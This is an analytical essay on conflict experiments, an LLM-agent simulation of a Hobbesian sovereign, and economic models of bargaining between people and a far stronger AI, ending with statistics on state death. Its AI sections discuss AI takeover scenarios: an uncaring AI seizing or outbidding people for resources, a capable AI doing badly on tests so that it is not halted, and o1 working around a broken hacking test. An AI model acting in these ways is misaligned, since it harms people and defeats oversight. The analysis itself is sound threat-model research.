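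In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. Paired subjects each divided an endowment between production and fighting, then shared their total output according to Hirshleifer's formula. The twelve versions differed in how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether subjects kept the same partner or changed partners each round.

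The poorer side generally gained ground when the model predicted it would, and not otherwise. Subjects also fought harder at m = 4. They put somewhat less into fighting than selfish, calculating players would have, but their choices were much closer to that prediction than to the cooperative solution, in which both sides would have hardly fought and earned more. Durham and colleagues found some drift towards cooperation by the sixteenth round and among subjects who kept the same partner, which they thought might reflect learning.

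The poor usually held something back when their best choice was to put everything into fighting. According to Abbink, Durham and colleagues noted that any mistake in such cases reduces fighting, because nobody can spend more than they have. In the 99-and-1 example at m = 1, such a mistake would hurt the weak side. If it put half of its unit into production while its rival still spent 9 on fighting, it would get 4.8 instead of 9.

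The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model. But its rules put all output into a common pool and did not allow anyone to destroy a rival, so it is not evidence that weak states or weak people face those incentives.

Carter and Anderton (2001), whose experiment Abbink also describes, tested a situation closer to that of a weak party that cannot hit back. Only the defender's output could be seized. The defender first chose how much to spend on fortification (f), and the attacker then chose how much to spend on attack (a). The defender kept f/(f + θa) of its output, where θ measures how effective attack is against defence. If θ is low, moderate fortification makes attack unprofitable. For example, suppose θ = 1/4 and the attacker can turn one unit of resources into one unit of output. If the defender spends a fifth of its resources on fortification, the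 attacker is no better off attacking than producing for itself.

Carter and Anderton tried three values of θ, with pairs playing eight rounds. More than half of all choices, and more than two thirds in the last rounds, matched the prediction exactly. Attackers chose their best reply 86.3 per cent of the time, which means they usually attacked when they stood to gain and left a well-defended rival alone when they did not. This supports the commenter who replied to Yudkowsky that strong countries hold back because they would lose too much in a war. It also supports Yudkowsky, who expects attackers to have less to lose in future.

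*On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) studies two players with equal endowments, who could avoid conflict if neither spent anything on it. Otherwise the winner decided how much of the loser's output to take, and in some versions the loser could destroy that output. Among players who met only once, the possibility of destruction could reduce fighting and leave more for everyone. That possibility is a small-scale example of holding cost, and it protects only a loser who has produced something the winner wants.

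Some pairs who met repeatedly stopped fighting entirely, often after a bad start. To stop fighting, players had to leave themselves open to attack and, when they won, not take what they could have. A player who misjudged a partner lost some points but could try again in the next round. Hoekstra doubts that people in Hobbes's natural condition could count on such a second chance.

### Protective groups in the laboratory

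An organised citizenry is harder to study in a two-player game. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) takes its question from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people without a government would form protective associations, and that one of these would eventually become dominant.

Smith and colleagues recruited 72 undergraduates for twelve sessions of six people each. Subjects started with a number of units that depended on their score in a short quiz, from 19 for the lowest score to 29 for the highest. Each unit earned a small amount of money every second unless its owner converted it to offence or defence. An attacker with o units of offence succeeded against a target with d units of defence with probability o/(o + d), and a successful attacker normally took one unit. Subjects could talk in an open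 chat room. In half of the sessions, called the Nozick treatment, they could also form groups whose members pooled defence automatically and lent one another offence. The other half, called the Hobbes treatment, had no groups.

Groups did not bring peace. On average, 27.7 per cent of units were earning money in the sessions with groups, compared with 35.1 per cent in the sessions without them. With six sessions of each kind, this difference could easily be chance. Results varied widely among the Hobbes sessions, which had no groups. Two reached 61 and 88 per cent, while the other four stayed between 12 and 22 per cent.

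In both of the peaceful Hobbes sessions, someone proposed a truce early and the rest eventually agreed. In one of them, the subjects then spent much of the remaining time returning what they had stolen. Talking alone was not enough, since sessions with chat did no better on average than eight earlier sessions that Powell and Wilson (2008) had run without it. In one session nearly everyone wanted a truce, but the others didn't trust the truce because one subject refused to answer. In another, all six subjects joined the same group and kept robbing one another at the same rate.

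Pooled defence did protect people against outsiders. In one session, five subjects ended up in a group whose combined defences the sixth could not break through. This partly supports the idea that organised people can do what a single person cannot, but the five were already stronger than the person they shut out. The best-endowed subject started with only about one and a half times as much as the worst-endowed, so no group faced an opponent with a hundred times its resources.

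A government may do better than voluntary groups. In an experiment by Duffy and Kim (2005), each member of a group of ten chose to be a producer or a predator. In some sessions, an additional player acted as a government and set how much producers had to spend on defence. Those sessions settled more quickly into a pattern that discouraged predation. In one session without a government, defence was so low that at times everybody became a predator, much like Hirshleifer's amorphy. But the government in the experiment had an incentive to maximise production, and therefore to protect producers, whereas a ruler who could use machines for production might have no such incentive to protect people.

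The subjects in these experiments risked little. Those in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* earned $14.50 on average, plus $7 for arriving on time. Smith and colleagues counted subjects as "terminated" once they had three units or fewer. In the most violent session, three subjects were terminated, and another subject brought two of them back by giving them units. Hirshleifer was sceptical of what small-stakes experiments show about human generosity.

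A risk of death might have made subjects keener on a truce, or quicker to strike first, as Hobbes would have expected of people who distrust each other. Someone who tolerates losing a unit to a thief in a game might still shoot a burglar who could kill them. The experiments also could not show whether a strong player would kill a troublesome weak one to avoid future fights, because each attack took only one or a few units. Although the subjects had no government inside the game, the experimenters acted as one from outside by enforcing the rules, keeping everyone anonymous and paying them in private. A subject who robbed the others for forty minutes could therefore go home safely.

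### Language-model agents and Hobbes's sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) also ran this kind of experiment, but with AI agents instead of students. They put nine agents based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, into a simulated world with scarce food. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber permanently became its superior and could take from it at will, but was supposed to protect it from others.

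In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single superior, which Dai and colleagues compare to Hobbes's sovereign. This took 21 days in one of the runs. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robberies fell from 39 per cent of actions before there was a sovereign to about 4 per cent afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent, and trade from 13 to 23 per cent. Agents normally remembered their last thirty interactions. When they could remember only the most recent events, they took more than 90 days on average to settle under one ruler, and some groups never did.

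This is weak evidence that AI systems would form a government of their own accord, because the instructions contained much of Hobbes's theory. The agents were told to be self-centred, to distrust strangers and to care about glory. They were also told that conceding made sense only after many defeats by the same opponent, and that robbing a subordinate would bring no fame. No agent ever gave anything away, as one would expect of agents told to be selfish. GPT-3.5 is also far less capable than current models, so even its unprompted behaviour would be a poor guide to theirs.

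Other simulations have used language models to play countries in the world wars or to manage a shared resource. *AgentSociety* (2025) simulated more than ten thousand agents to study political polarisation and universal basic income. Simulations of this size could test whether large groups of weak agents organise more successfully than six students did, but only if the rules allow for a much stronger rival.

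In *Artificial Leviathan*, a simulation by Dai and colleagues, an agent's chance of winning a fight depended on the difference between its strength and its opponent's. Strengths were normally drawn from a narrow range around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent with a strength of 0.3 still had a 31 per cent chance of beating one with a strength of 1.1. An agent would have needed a lead of about 4.6, or twenty-three standard deviations, to win 99 fights out of 100. The researchers kept the range narrow because an extreme imbalance could have let one agent dominate the rest too early and ended the simulation.

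## Models of bargaining between humans and much stronger AI systems

The rivals in Hirshleifer's model fight in every round, even when both would gain from a deal to stop. Two papers model a much stronger AI that could settle for less than everything, and examine how much people would keep. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, finds that a selfish AI would usually leave people enough to go on producing. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni finds that people stay as well off as they were before AI only while the AI needs them, fears them or cares about them.

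### Thompson's AI and the zinc

Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own. He starts with an AI that governments can still punish, then worsens the humans' position one step at a time. He ranks the payoffs without assigning them values, so the numbers below are illustrations.

In the model with sanctions, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish the AI at some loss to themselves, for example by cutting off its electricity. Suppose the AI gains 100 from unpunished theft and 60 from trade, but loses 20 if it steals and is punished. It will trade if it expects punishment. Suppose also that people lose 50 if they accept the theft. If they would lose only 30 by punishing it, they will punish, so the AI trades. If they would lose 70, they will accept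 the theft, so the AI steals.

Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People who lose everything can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking only some of the zinc. Thompson ranks its payoffs in each period as S > T > L > E, where S is the gain from stealing everything, T is the gain from skimming, L is what it can still collect after people have fled, and E is the gain from trade. The AI never trades, because taking always pays better. It skims if

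δ(S − L) ≥ S − T

Here δ measures patience, from 0 for an AI that cares only about today to nearly 1 for an AI that values the future almost as much as the present. If S = 100, T = 40 and L = 10, the AI skims when δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 to the AI and stealing is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so it steals.

People can credibly threaten to leave because the rival AI takes less than everything. Thompson suggests that it might take less because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. People would gain nothing by fleeing to an AI as greedy as the one they left.

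People are worse off under a lone ruler because they have nowhere else to go. But they have little reason to mine zinc if the ruler takes all of it, so a patient AI would take only part of it as tax. The same inequality applies as before, with taxes replacing skimming and lower output replacing flight. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has a stake in what it produces. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, as some monarchs did, to encourage people to invest. He accepts that the same logic covers slavery, in which the AI would feed and educate its slaves to the extent that this raised their output.

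In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no stake in the future. People move first. If they mine a lot of zinc, the AI will steal it, so they mine only enough for themselves. The AI can then steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay them in advance to mine more. The AI chooses to pay if β ≥ I/E, where β is its patience over the short wait for delivery, I is the value of ignoring people and E is the value of the zinc it buys. If I = 30 and E = 60, β must be at least a half. If the AI is less patient, it leaves people alone and they live at subsistence.

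Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonisation. The case requires that the stronger party cannot force people to work. King Leopold's agents in the Congo later found a way to do so, by taking women hostage until the men of their villages brought in enough rubber.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if people cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns against giving AIs only short-term goals, which some safety researchers have proposed in the hope of making AIs less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. He thinks a powerful AI with only short-term goals would have more reason to plunder.

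### What people fall back on

In Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a blogger who welcomed Thompson's paper complained that people who expect AI doom were still not producing serious models. A year later, Mohseni's paper presented a serious model with a pessimistic result.

How a weak party fares in bargaining depends on its fallback position, which is what it is left with if bargaining fails. It will not accept less than this, but bargaining theory does not guarantee it more, and the fallback can be worse than what it had before the two sides met. In Hirshleifer's contest between sides with 99 units and 1 unit, the weak side ends up with 9 if fighting is indecisive (m = 1), so it would refuse any deal worth less than 9. If fighting is very decisive (m = 4), it ends up with 0.8, so it would be sensible to accept a deal worth 0.9, even though it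 started with 1.

Mohseni's model has one unit of resources, all of which people held before AI. With AI, people get a share x and the AI gets the rest, but resources in human hands become s times as productive. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), so each additional bit of resources helps less than the last. Before AI, both s and x were 1, so welfare was 0.632. People are exactly as well off as before if their share is x_h = 1/s. If s is 5, x_h is 0.2, so people could lose four fifths of the world's resources and be no worse off.

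The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help, so an AI with θ = 1 does not need people at all. To get their help, an AI must leave them at least enough to sustain human workers, institutions and infrastructure. Its capability, κ, is how much it produces towards its own goal from each unit of resources.

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all.

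1. If people help and keep a share x, the AI produces κ(1 − x).
2. If it takes everything and does without them, it produces κθ.
3. It therefore prefers their help only if x is less than 1 − θ.
4. People are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h, and they can do their work only if x is at least the share that sustains it.

So exchange can leave both sides better off only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of x_h and the share that sustains human work. If x_h is 0.2 and human work needs 0.05, θ must be below 0.8. An AI that could produce 70 per cent of its output alone would give people up to 30 per cent of the resources. One that could produce 90 per cent alone would give them at most 10 per cent, which is half of what they need. The AI's overall capability cancels out of the condition, so a highly capable AI that needs human engineers to run its power stations has more reason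 to give people resources than a less capable one that can run them alone.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get one. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only their fallback or the minimum that sustains their work, whichever is better for them. Suppose people would lose half of their earlier welfare if bargaining broke down, and the AI could produce half of its output alone. The AI could give them almost half of the resources and still do better than it would without a deal, but it would offer about 7.6 per cent, which would leave them half as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A good deal was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but people got one without the AI caring about them in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

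People might also be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this by γ, the output the AI would lose as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The threat raises the maximum the AI would give people from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Once the AI is fully independent, θ is 1, and people need γ above x_h. If x_h is 0.2, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce.

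That becomes harder as the AI improves. If people can destroy 3 units of output, γ is 0.3 when κ is 10 but only 0.003 when κ is 1,000. Many weak states rely on this kind of threat. The Soviet Union did not need Finland in 1940, but conquering the rest of it would have meant too many losses. That protection might not have lasted if Soviet industry had grown a hundredfold while Finland's army stayed the same.

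### How much the AI would have to care

If the AI neither needs people nor fears them, people keep their earlier standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight α in the AI's decisions, from 0 to 1, and gives the AI's own goal the remaining weight. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and provides 0.632 of human welfare. For the AI to be willing, 0.632α must be at least (1 − α)κx_h, which means that

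α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

If x_h is 0.2, the required weight is at least 0.76 at κ = 10 and 0.997 at κ = 1,000. The required weight is somewhat higher for an AI that can dictate terms, 0.84 at κ = 10, because it stops giving as soon as the next unit would do more for its own goal than for people.

These figures depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's output, so 0.76 means little by itself. Mohseni's claim is about the trend towards 1, which holds for any fixed choice of units. The trend depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people who are just as well off as before AI. The premise fails if the AI's goal can be satisfied. It also fails if AI makes the resources people hold more productive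 as fast as it raises its own capability, because people then need an ever smaller share.

| AI's capability (κ) | Weight needed if resources in human hands are 5 times as productive | Weight needed if they are κ times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.61 |

Mohseni doubts that people's needs will shrink that fast. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, but only up to a point.

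Yudkowsky has argued for something close to the premise of insatiable goals. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI that was collecting all the Sun's light to spare Earth's portion with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would have no reason to pay.

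Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want all the sunlight because systems that do not give up easily are more profitable, so companies will keep training them. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking test, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is much less than wanting unlimited energy. He also argues that an AI with a hundred different goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy would always help it achieve. This seems more plausible, but Mohseni's premise also requires the value of that energy to the AI to keep growing compared with its value to people.

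If people needed only one part in 2.2 billion of the resources, the weight required by Mohseni's formula would be less than one in a million even at κ = 1,000. An AI that cared very slightly about humans might therefore leave them the sunlight they need, but an AI that didn't care about them at all would still take it.

Care may also disappear as AIs compete. Suppose caring AIs leave 20 per cent of their resources to people and uncaring ones leave nothing. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the uncaring ones will spread unless they expect to lose at least 20 per cent in penalties. Inspectors who catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of what those AIs have impose an average loss of 15 per cent, which is too little. If the inspectors are themselves AIs, corruption among them lowers the expected penalty further. With detection at 80 per cent and confiscation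 of half, for example, whichever type starts out in the majority wins. Developers could counter this by retiring uncaring AIs, which Mohseni counts as a penalty, but they would have to be able to recognise them.

### Where the two models part

Both models include a strong AI that may not care about people at all, and their results do not contradict each other. The models differ in that Thompson's stronger AI continues to want what people make, while Mohseni's eventually stops wanting it.

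Thompson's model includes this assumption as T > L, which means that taxing people brings the AI more each period than it could get after robbing them. In the example, taxes bring in 40 and the ruins bring in 10. Suppose instead that the AI can run the zinc mines with its own robots and get 60 from them. If it takes everything, it gets 100 today and 60 in every later period, which is better than 40 per period however patient it is. At δ = 0.9, theft is worth 640 to it and taxation 400. A more patient AI is no longer safer for people, because it also values the mines' future output more. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs therefore holds only for AIs that need people.

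Competition among AIs has the same limit. In Thompson's model, people can flee because a rival wants their zinc. Mohseni finds that AIs bidding for human help will raise the human share to 1 − θ but no further, where θ is the fraction of its output an AI could produce without people. If θ is 95 per cent, even a hundred rival AIs would offer people at most 5 per cent of the resources.

Thompson expects AI to keep wanting human output because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better at mining zinc than we are, but its computing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines, so it would leave the zinc to us. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024). In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth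 $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, the human doctor should see the patient. He argues that more computing power does not change this, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it.

Comparative advantage shows that the doctor adds something, so θ is below 1. People stay as well off as before only if what they add is also worth more than the resources they use. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level. Noah Smith largely agrees. His argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit humans, such as a shortage of chips. He writes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, starving people to run data centres could make economic sense. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because chip factories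 are so expensive and partly because most governments would prevent it.

Nobody knows how long AI will need people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human advantages will narrow to physical tasks and work whose results are hard to measure, and describes even people's advantage in handling unforeseen situations as provisional. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI systems will become less dependent on people as they become more capable. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, as some economists expect, Thompson's results could continue to apply for a long time.

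In biology, stronger partners have sometimes stopped needing weaker ones. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells they live in, have lasted for well over a billion years, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do one of its essential jobs. Domestic animals often survive because people want them, but people also decide which ones breed.

### An AI with no use for people

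Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued in a reply to a critic that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. He expects that as human labour becomes less important, AIs will find it easier to harm people but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might want to fight them.

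Barnett considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill without malice when they clear forests. He gives three reasons to doubt it. Humans can talk, plan and make agreements, so AIs could more easily accommodate them. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors, much as young people have a selfish reason to support decent treatment of the old. Finally, people might upgrade themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers.

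The norm is the least convincing of the three reasons, because it could leave humans out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues this about rules among AIs in general. The other two reasons describe abilities that people would have. The ability to make agreements would help people only if AIs gained something from those agreements, and the ability to upgrade would help only if AIs let people keep the resources to do it.

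The hunter-gatherer example also leaves out conflict over land. Botswana's government moved San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, although they threatened no one. In 2006, the country's High Court ruled that the 2002 removals were unlawful, but people facing a superintelligence might have no court to turn to.

Mohseni accepts Barnett's point for an AI that can get all it wants without taking anything people have. If bargaining failed, people would lose the benefits of dealing with the AI but would be no worse off than if they had never met it. An AI with insatiable goals, however, would want people's resources, and could get them without fighting by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. Mohseni adds that people who want to be able to correct an AI, as well as live comfortably, need it to care about them at least somewhat even if its goals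 are modest, because correction interferes with those goals.

Barnett's critic also argued that negotiation itself could be dangerous, because each new deal could be worse for people than the last. Over time, AIs would lose less from a war and people would have less to offer. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death if they did not resist, which would still be better for both sides than a war. Barnett replied that AIs would create so much wealth that people could still expect something like a comfortable retirement, though he admitted that he had not fully defended this. More wealth does make retirement cheaper to provide, but on Mohseni's account it gives an uncaring and independent AI no reason to provide it.

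Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but might still harm them, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that has no use for their money.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which, when some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the weaker ones do not buy the stronger ones' products in equilibrium and gain nothing from them. If the same held for people and AI systems, people would live in their own economy alongside a much richer one. Whether that was tolerable would depend on what they still owned.

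### Land, food and energy

A weak state that nobody needs can often live on its own land. During Japan's two centuries of near-isolation, its farmers did not have to be useful to Dutch or Chinese merchants, because the government controlled the territory and kept foreigners from buying up the rice fields. Such a state has a tolerable fallback as long as nobody invades.

Most people do not have this fallback as individuals. They rent their homes or have a mortgage, and they buy food grown on other people's land with wages from someone else's business. If a data centre operator will pay ten times as much for a field as the crops on it are worth, the farmer who owns the field can sell it and get rich. The labourer who worked on it loses a job, and everyone who bought the crops has to buy elsewhere. When this happens in enough places, people without property may be unable to afford food, even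 though nobody has attacked them or broken a law.

Noah Smith gives examples of the rich outbidding local people for necessities. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In the late nineteenth century, cash crops probably worsened an Indian famine that killed millions. He also notes that horses disappeared because city land and the human effort of caring for them became more valuable in other uses, not because of a lack of cheap feed.

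*Wages under superintelligence* argues that tools could become unaffordable too, because a superintelligence that produces more than people do from every unit of capital would outbid them for machines and buildings. Workers would then earn only what they could make with their bare hands, even if the total amount of capital were growing rapidly. A carpenter who could not afford a saw, for example, would earn less than carpenters do today.

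A group of people could do better by acting more like a state. If they owned land and power stations together and refused to sell them, rising prices could not drive them out. A government could protect a whole population in a similar way by reserving farmland or taxing AI companies to pay for food. But the AI, or the people who control it, would still have to respect the group's ownership.

For disempowered citizens, the bidder may be their own government. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party in his model is whoever controls it. In that case, θ measures how well those rulers can do without everyone else, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. Citizens could ask their government to block a sale of farmland to a foreign buyer, so they are in a worse position when their own ruler can redirect the country's farmland to power generation.

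### Deals made before the balance shifts

People might try to secure a fallback while AI still depends on them. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can halt the development of more capable AI and keep the deal they have. Continuing might make both sides richer, but people will halt if they expect the later deal to leave them worse off. The AI could prevent this by making a binding promise in advance to give them a good share. An ordinary promise would not help, because a stronger AI would have no reason to keep it.

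In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the two periods. If the AI does not care about people at all, people halt development in 65 per cent of the cases Mohseni tried, although both sides could have gained by continuing. If the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, the figure rises to 86 per cent, because the AI offers people a better deal in the first period and they then have more to lose. At a weight of 0.998 or above, people never halt development when both sides could gain by continuing.

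People also need to know when to halt an AI. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it is well disposed towards them and only wants to continue its work. The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks that hidden information and unreliable promises are unusually likely to cause war between humans and AI. In Mohseni's model, these two problems can waste large gains even without a war.

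States have the same difficulty when one of them expects to become much stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines such a case, in an agreement between the United States and China. Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AI to future terms while people can still halt development, but these devices must also bind an AI that may later be able to get around them. He doubts that giving AIs property and contract rights would be enough, since those rights encourage trade only while the AI gains more from trade than from theft.

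### Who controls what the AI needs

The AI may need something from humans without needing any particular human. Suppose it needs a mineral that ten identical groups can supply, and each group would have 2 if it sold nothing. If nine groups ask for 5, the tenth can win the contract by asking for 4. The groups keep undercutting one another until the price falls to 2, so the supplier is no better off than if it had sold nothing. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the mineral. Suppliers keep their leverage only if the AI cannot get the same thing elsewhere, either because one group controls it or because several have agreed not to undercut each other.

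Weak states differ greatly in how easily other suppliers could replace them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands influence out of proportion to its army, while a country that exports bananas has many competitors. A single worker is usually easy to replace too, which is why workers form unions. But a union has no scarce labor to withhold if machines can do its members' work.

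Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. Even if the AI gives this elite's welfare no weight, the elite stays as well off as before AI until the AI could produce 92 per cent of its output alone. To stay as well off, the rest of the population needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when it could produce only half of its output alone, and 0.96 when it could produce 90 per cent. People could therefore be better off on average than before AI while most of them were worse off.

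The gap in this example comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a conflict. If both groups were equal in these respects, the majority would need no care from the AI at the halfway point. Mohseni's result about competing suppliers gives a reason to expect unequal bargaining power, since the AI can replace one ordinary worker with another. It does not show that the majority must also lose more in a conflict, which would depend partly on whether the elite chose to protect them.

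The same reasoning applies to an AI that is weaker than the states around it. A company that can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon has little reason to make concessions to keep its current one. If only one AI could operate a country's power grid, it would be in a much stronger bargaining position until someone trained a replacement.

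## The record of conquest, occupation and the death of states

Thompson's and Mohseni's models show when a strong party would gain by taking everything from a weak one. Strong states have faced the choice of whether to do this to weaker states for centuries, and political scientists have counted how often the weaker state disappeared.

### How often states die

*State Death* (2007), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, was the first systematic book on the subject. It lists 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, 50 of them violently. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's "formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". A state can die in this sense while its people live on, as East Germany's did.

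Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. If there were about 65 states at a time, each had roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year, or about 40 per cent over a century.

Location mattered more than strength to whether a state survived. The states most at risk were buffer states (those lying between two rivals), such as Poland in the late eighteenth century and Korea in the early twentieth. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) explains that each rival fears the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so both have a reason to seize it first. According to Knowt's student notes on the article, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently in a given year, while military power and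 alliances made no clear difference.

So rivalry among the strong can destroy weak states as well as protect them. It helped Siam, but Poland did not survive between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Rivalry among AI systems could likewise protect people or harm them. In Thompson's model, it helps people because they can flee from a greedy AI to a less greedy one. But if people's land and power stations would strengthen whichever AI took them first, each AI might seize them to keep them from its rivals.

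Violent state deaths became rare after 1945. According to the notes on Fazal's article, the risk fell to about 6 per cent of its earlier level, which would reduce the 40 per cent chance per century to about 3 per cent. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within months. Fazal attributes most of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter contains. Governments had selfish reasons to uphold the norm, since wars over land had been ruinous and trade gave them access to other countries' resources without invading.

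Secure borders did not always help the people inside them. Fazal mentions Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his country.

State deaths come in waves, so it is hard to know how long the change will last. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, places these waves around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. That is three waves in the 129 years up to 1945, or one every 43 years. If waves still came at random at that rate, the chance of none between 1945 and 2026 would be about 15 per cent. The absence of a wave since 1945 is therefore fairly good evidence that something changed, but much weaker than eighty independent safe years would be.

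Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, examines whether the calm is ending. He estimates that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Another 7 per cent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the last twenty years. Long-settled borders tend to stay settled, partly because people on both sides come to rely on them.

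Schultz separates two kinds of explanation for the decline in conquest. If it happened because modern economies depend less on land and modern wars cost more, it should continue. If it depended on American leadership, open trade and respect for the norm against conquest, there is more reason to worry that it will reverse. In a March 2025 essay, Fazal warned that other powers would be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia kept part of Ukraine, especially if other governments recognised the transfer. The economic reasons for the decline might weaken too, if AI made land for power stations and data centres much more valuable.

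### The states that nobody counted

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American scholar Kenneth Waltz wrote, "Few states die; many firms do." He compared states to firms in a market, arguing that states that neglect their security decline just as firms that lose money do. He bet that states such as the Soviet Union and Uganda were more likely to be around in a hundred years than firms such as Ford, IBM and Shell. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and all three firms are still in business.

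Waltz was right that conquest had become rare by the time he wrote, and one lost bet does not refute him. But as Rendall points out, a low death rate is a problem for Waltz's own theory, because competition cannot weed out imprudent states if nearly all of them survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped being great powers and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. Luck and geography also matter. Germany invaded Belgium and Norway in 1940 but not Switzerland or Sweden, and better diplomacy is unlikely to explain the difference.

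A bigger problem is that the usual statistics leave out most of the states that died. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, includes early states only if they had diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. According to a review of *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books, this rule yields only 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, who wrote the book, count about 219.

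The two lists converge around the First World War, by which time European empires had absorbed most of the missing states. In *Colonization*, Griffiths (2025) writes that this may have been the largest extinction of states in history. Most statistical research on nineteenth-century war and diplomacy leaves these states out.

A list that requires diplomatic missions tends to leave out the states that were more likely to die. Fazal found that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than those where the imperial powers had opened embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never established diplomatic missions there, and it later took over all three. Such a list therefore understates how often states died.

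If, for example, 12 of the 23 states on the standard list for 1820 survived, along with a fifth of the other 196, the survival rate would be 52 per cent on the standard list but only 23 per cent overall. The second figure depends on my assumption about the missing states, and the standard list provides no way to check whether that assumption is too low.

Fazal recognised the problem and, as she describes in *State Membership in the International System*, searched British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, then added the signatories to the standard list. Her book has 50 violent state deaths, compared with 35, according to the student notes, in her 2004 article, which used the standard list.

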